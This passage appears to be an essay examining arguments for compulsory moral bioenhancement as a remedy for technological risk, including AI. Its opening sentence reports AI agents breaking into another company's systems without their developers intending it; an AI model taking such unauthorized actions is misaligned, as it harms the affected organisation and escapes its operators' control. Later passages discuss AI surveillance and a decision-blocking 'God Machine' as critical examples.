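Of the argument's premises, malice fits AI least well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, though nobody at OpenAI had wanted them to. Kinder engineers would have prevented it only if they had also been more careful. The bioethicist John Harris made a similar objection in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), borrowing the astronomer Martin Rees's warning about "global village idiots". Persson and Savulescu accept that negligence is also dangerous, and claim only that better morals are necessary, not sufficient.

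### Is it easier to harm than to help?

In 2007 a student at Virginia Tech shot and killed 32 people, most of them within minutes. Persson and Savulescu say that hardly anybody gets the chance to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris calls this absurd. In 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. A government can also save thousands of lives by voting for a vaccine programme.

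Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save lives only because he was sitting near a bomber, while any driver could plough into a crowd on any day. A human life depends on many conditions, and removing one is enough to end it. Their reply is stronger than the objection, but it proves less than their argument needs. Life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, so people have evidently used their powers to help far more than to kill. The premise that harming is easier than helping matters most for extinction, because one act could permanently end human life and no single act could permanently prevent that.

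Tsvi Benson-Tilsen uses a similar premise to argue for raising human intelligence. Persson and Savulescu conclude the opposite, arguing that greater intelligence would speed up science and so make worse weapons available to the few people who want to use them. Both effects are plausible, and which one is larger depends on how much skill a particular harm requires.

Harris took Persson and Savulescu to be recommending that science wait for better morals, and objected that people would die of diseases it could have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that a delay would hold up moral enhancement, which needs the same science. Persson and Savulescu deny recommending a delay and ask why we can't pursue both science and moral enhancement. That answers the objection, but it means accepting, for now, the danger they warned about.

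### How many people would have to change?

Nick Bostrom considers the same remedy in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial white balls, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For instance, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, cities would soon have been destroyed. He lists four ways to stabilise such a world: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, policing that prevents nearly every attack, and effective global government.

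Bostrom doubts that changing motives would help much against a weapon that anybody could make, because a very small number of destructive people might be enough. He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy civilisation if they could, or about 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would need 1 such person, 10, 100, 1,000 or more, so treat each tenfold step as equally likely. The chance that R people are enough is then proportional to log R:

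log₁₀ 8,000 ≈ 3.9, and log₁₀ 4,000 ≈ 3.6

Halving the number of potential destroyers therefore cuts the risk by about 8%. A treatment that reformed 99% of them would leave 80 people and cut the risk by only about half. The astronomer Milan Ćirković's proposal to reduce their number by deradicalising extremists is limited for the same reason.

Ordinary selfishness is also hard to reduce enough to prevent a disaster. Suppose that half the world's people would each do something for a 1% rise in income, even though it would ruin civilisation if enough people did it. If they became altruistic enough to require a 2% rise, that would prevent the disaster only if the gain were between 1% and 2%.

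Bostrom is more hopeful where only a few governments have the dangerous technology. Rivals who felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would be much less likely to strike first. The race to build superintelligence resembles this case. In Joe Carlsmith's example, two rival countries do better to hold back if they trust each other and don't much mind sharing the future. More goodwill between a few hundred politicians and executives could lead rivals to hold back, without altering 8 billion people. But these leaders would have to want the change, and they would still have to believe in the danger.

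Bostrom puts more weight on policing and global government. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that AI monitors all day. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

### Compulsory, and secret

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu concluded that because the people who most need better morals are the least likely to ask for them, any safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water" (quoted in Prindle Institute, 2022).

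The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2018) that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it is a public-health measure, and that by the standards of public-health ethics it is better to give it to people without their knowledge. Unlike an open programme, he argues, a secret one would not have to punish people who refused. He extended the argument to pandemics and climate change in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021).

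Alexander Zambrano objected that a secret programme fails the conditions for restricting liberty in the name of public health, and that it damages people's autonomy more than an open one. Crutchfield rejects both points in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). Zambrano's objection is stronger, at least by the standards of consent that courts and doctors developed after smallpox and Tuskegee. Henning Jacobson knew what the board of health wanted from him, so he could refuse, pay a fine and appeal. People dosed in secret could not appeal, or tell a doctor that the dose seemed to be making them ill. Crutchfield claims only that moral enhancement should be secret if it is compulsory, so anyone who finds secret dosing monstrous can treat the claim as an argument against compulsion.

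### The Soviet "new man"

Governments have tried before to make whole populations less selfish. The historian Richard Weikart, writing in Public Discourse, compares Savulescu's aims with those of Marxism, which he counts among several ideologies that promised to improve humanity but ended up dehumanising people.

The Bolsheviks expected a new society to produce a new kind of person, who would put the collective first. Leon Trotsky predicted in 1924 that the average human being would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. The state took over the schools, enrolled children in the Young Pioneers, persecuted the churches and held up exceptional workers as models. It also used forced labour. Between 1931 and 1933 more than 100,000 prisoners dug a canal from the White Sea towards the Baltic, and at least 12,000 of them died. A group of well-known writers published a book about how the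 work had "reforged" thieves and saboteurs into good citizens.

The Soviet government taught nearly everyone to read, but it had much less success in making people less selfish. Stealing from state workplaces was common, and people relied on favours and connections to get scarce goods. In 1990 the economists Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov surveyed people in Moscow and New York by telephone about prices, profits and fairness, and found broadly similar attitudes. Communist rule did change some attitudes in East Germany, though not necessarily by making people less selfish. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that, after reunification, East Germans wanted more state provision than West Germans did. The two researchers expected this difference to take a generation or two to disappear.

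Persson and Savulescu could cite this Soviet history to support their claim that traditional methods are too weak. But it also counts against them, because officials who believed they were creating better people could regard anyone who resisted as faulty material, and an effective drug would not remove that temptation.

### Canada's residential schools

Persson and Savulescu's comparison with education is less reassuring than it sounds, because compulsory education can do terrible harm. From the 1880s the Canadian government paid churches to run boarding schools meant to make Indigenous children live and think like white Canadians. Minton's *Do not forget them* describes how staff separated children from their families and made them forget their languages and cultures, believing this helped the children and the nation. From 1920 the law let officials compel attendance. More than 150,000 First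 Nations, Inuit and Métis children attended before the last schools closed in the late 1990s.

Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission took statements from more than 6,000 people and, in its 2015 report, called the policy cultural genocide. It identified about 3,200 deaths, with tuberculosis the most common recorded cause. In about a third of these cases, nobody had recorded the child's name. Former pupils had filed nearly 38,000 claims for physical or sexual abuse. The teaching was also poor, and in the 1940s and 1950s about two in five first-grade pupils did not move up to second grade. The schools failed to absorb Indigenous peoples into white society, but they broke up families and left many languages with few young speakers.

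*The failed attempt to criminalize “denialism” should not end the argument* (2026), a Dead Wild Roses blog post, accepts that this record is ugly but adds that some former pupils gained literacy or a trade. They may well have, but a day school near home could have taught them the same things.

Moral enhancement with drugs wouldn't require taking children from their parents, so it would avoid much of this harm. But the people administering it might still confuse morality with their own customs, as the officials did. The officials treated speaking Cree or practising an Indigenous religion as a fault to correct, and sincerely thought they were doing good.

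### Who decides what counts as better?

Britain once used a drug to correct what its law treated as immorality. In 1952 a court convicted Alan Turing of gross indecency for a relationship with a man, and he accepted a year of hormone treatment to avoid prison. Persson and Savulescu themselves cite hormonal castration as an effective way to reduce the risk that paedophiles will abuse children. Their purpose is very different, but the drugs act on sexual desire whether they are used to prevent abuse or to enforce a prejudice.

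*Moral enhancement wont work* (2014), a student essay from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, argues that the plan is circular. If people's morals are too poor for them to handle technology, the same morals will shape the enhancement programme. In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer fears that a large programme with a fixed idea of goodness would suppress moral disagreement, which societies need. He is less worried about "indirect" enhancement, which would improve how people reason without dictating what they conclude.

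Persson and Savulescu can answer that nearly everybody values altruism and justice. But agreement on those values wouldn't settle the dispute over AI. Some people want to halt AI out of concern for everyone alive, and others want to speed it up because sick people need new medicines. A more altruistic public would still have to choose between halting AI and speeding it up, and the choice depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is.

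### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what you can't avoid doing, so an enhancement that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy virtue along with freedom.

Persson and Savulescu reply that decent people already find it psychologically impossible to do some terrible things, and nobody thinks they are less free for it. They argue that if free choice is compatible with our choices having causes, a treatment only changes those causes, and if it isn't, no treatment can fully control us. This is a good answer for somebody who asks for the treatment, but it works less well for compulsion, because a person can object to what the state does to her even if she keeps her free will.

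*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) defends an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts everyone's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. It argues that people would keep extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies the freedom they would lose. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris asks whether anything that takes away the choice to try to be good can be a moral enhancement. Robert Sparrow objects in *Better living through chemistry* that people would be unfree even if the machine never intervened, because whoever controlled it would have power over them. The machine would also have to read and overrule the intentions of everybody on Earth. It would be one of the most dangerous AI systems anyone could build, so it can hardly serve as protection against dangerous AI.

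### Drugs, schools and rules

No known drug reliably improves conduct. Persson and Savulescu conceded in 2008 that treatment of this kind was possible "only to a very small extent", and in 2011 that it might well come too late. The hormone oxytocin once looked promising. In a 2005 experiment, 45% of players who inhaled it trusted a stranger with all their money, compared with 21% of those who took a placebo. A replication with 677 people, published in 2020, found no overall effect. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, the bias Persson and Savulescu most want to reduce.

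BioEdge reports that Veljko Dubljević and a colleague reviewed the main candidates for moral bioenhancement and found no evidence that deep brain stimulation affects moral behaviour. Dubljević also questions whether making people's decisions more utilitarian (more concerned with total benefit) would make them more moral. Interest has since spread to psychedelics. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* describes a planned review of the ethical arguments about them, not of whether they work. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found the whole debate polarised, with no consensus on any important point.

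Ordinary upbringing has better evidence behind it, and Harris considers it the only proven method. In a German trial, Fabian Kosse and colleagues offered a volunteer mentor for a year to randomly chosen children from poorer families. On average, these children became more altruistic, trusting and helpful, and the difference was still there two years after the programme ended. Supporters of biological enhancement can fairly say that schooling already shapes character, often without asking the child. But pupils can argue with their teachers, and parents can see what the school is doing.

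Persson and Savulescu think education has achieved too little since Socrates. Yet they quote Steven Pinker's estimate that wars at the rate of a typical tribal society would have killed 2 billion people in the 20th century, instead of 100 million. Historians dispute the tribal figures, but if they are even roughly right, conduct improved enormously while human biology stayed much the same. Laws and security measures are part of the explanation. As Persson and Savulescu note, they stop the few pilots, doctors and chefs who might harm the hundreds of people whose lives depend on them. The equivalent for AI would be rules for the people who run the laboratories, which governments could write long before anyone found a drug to make those people morally better.
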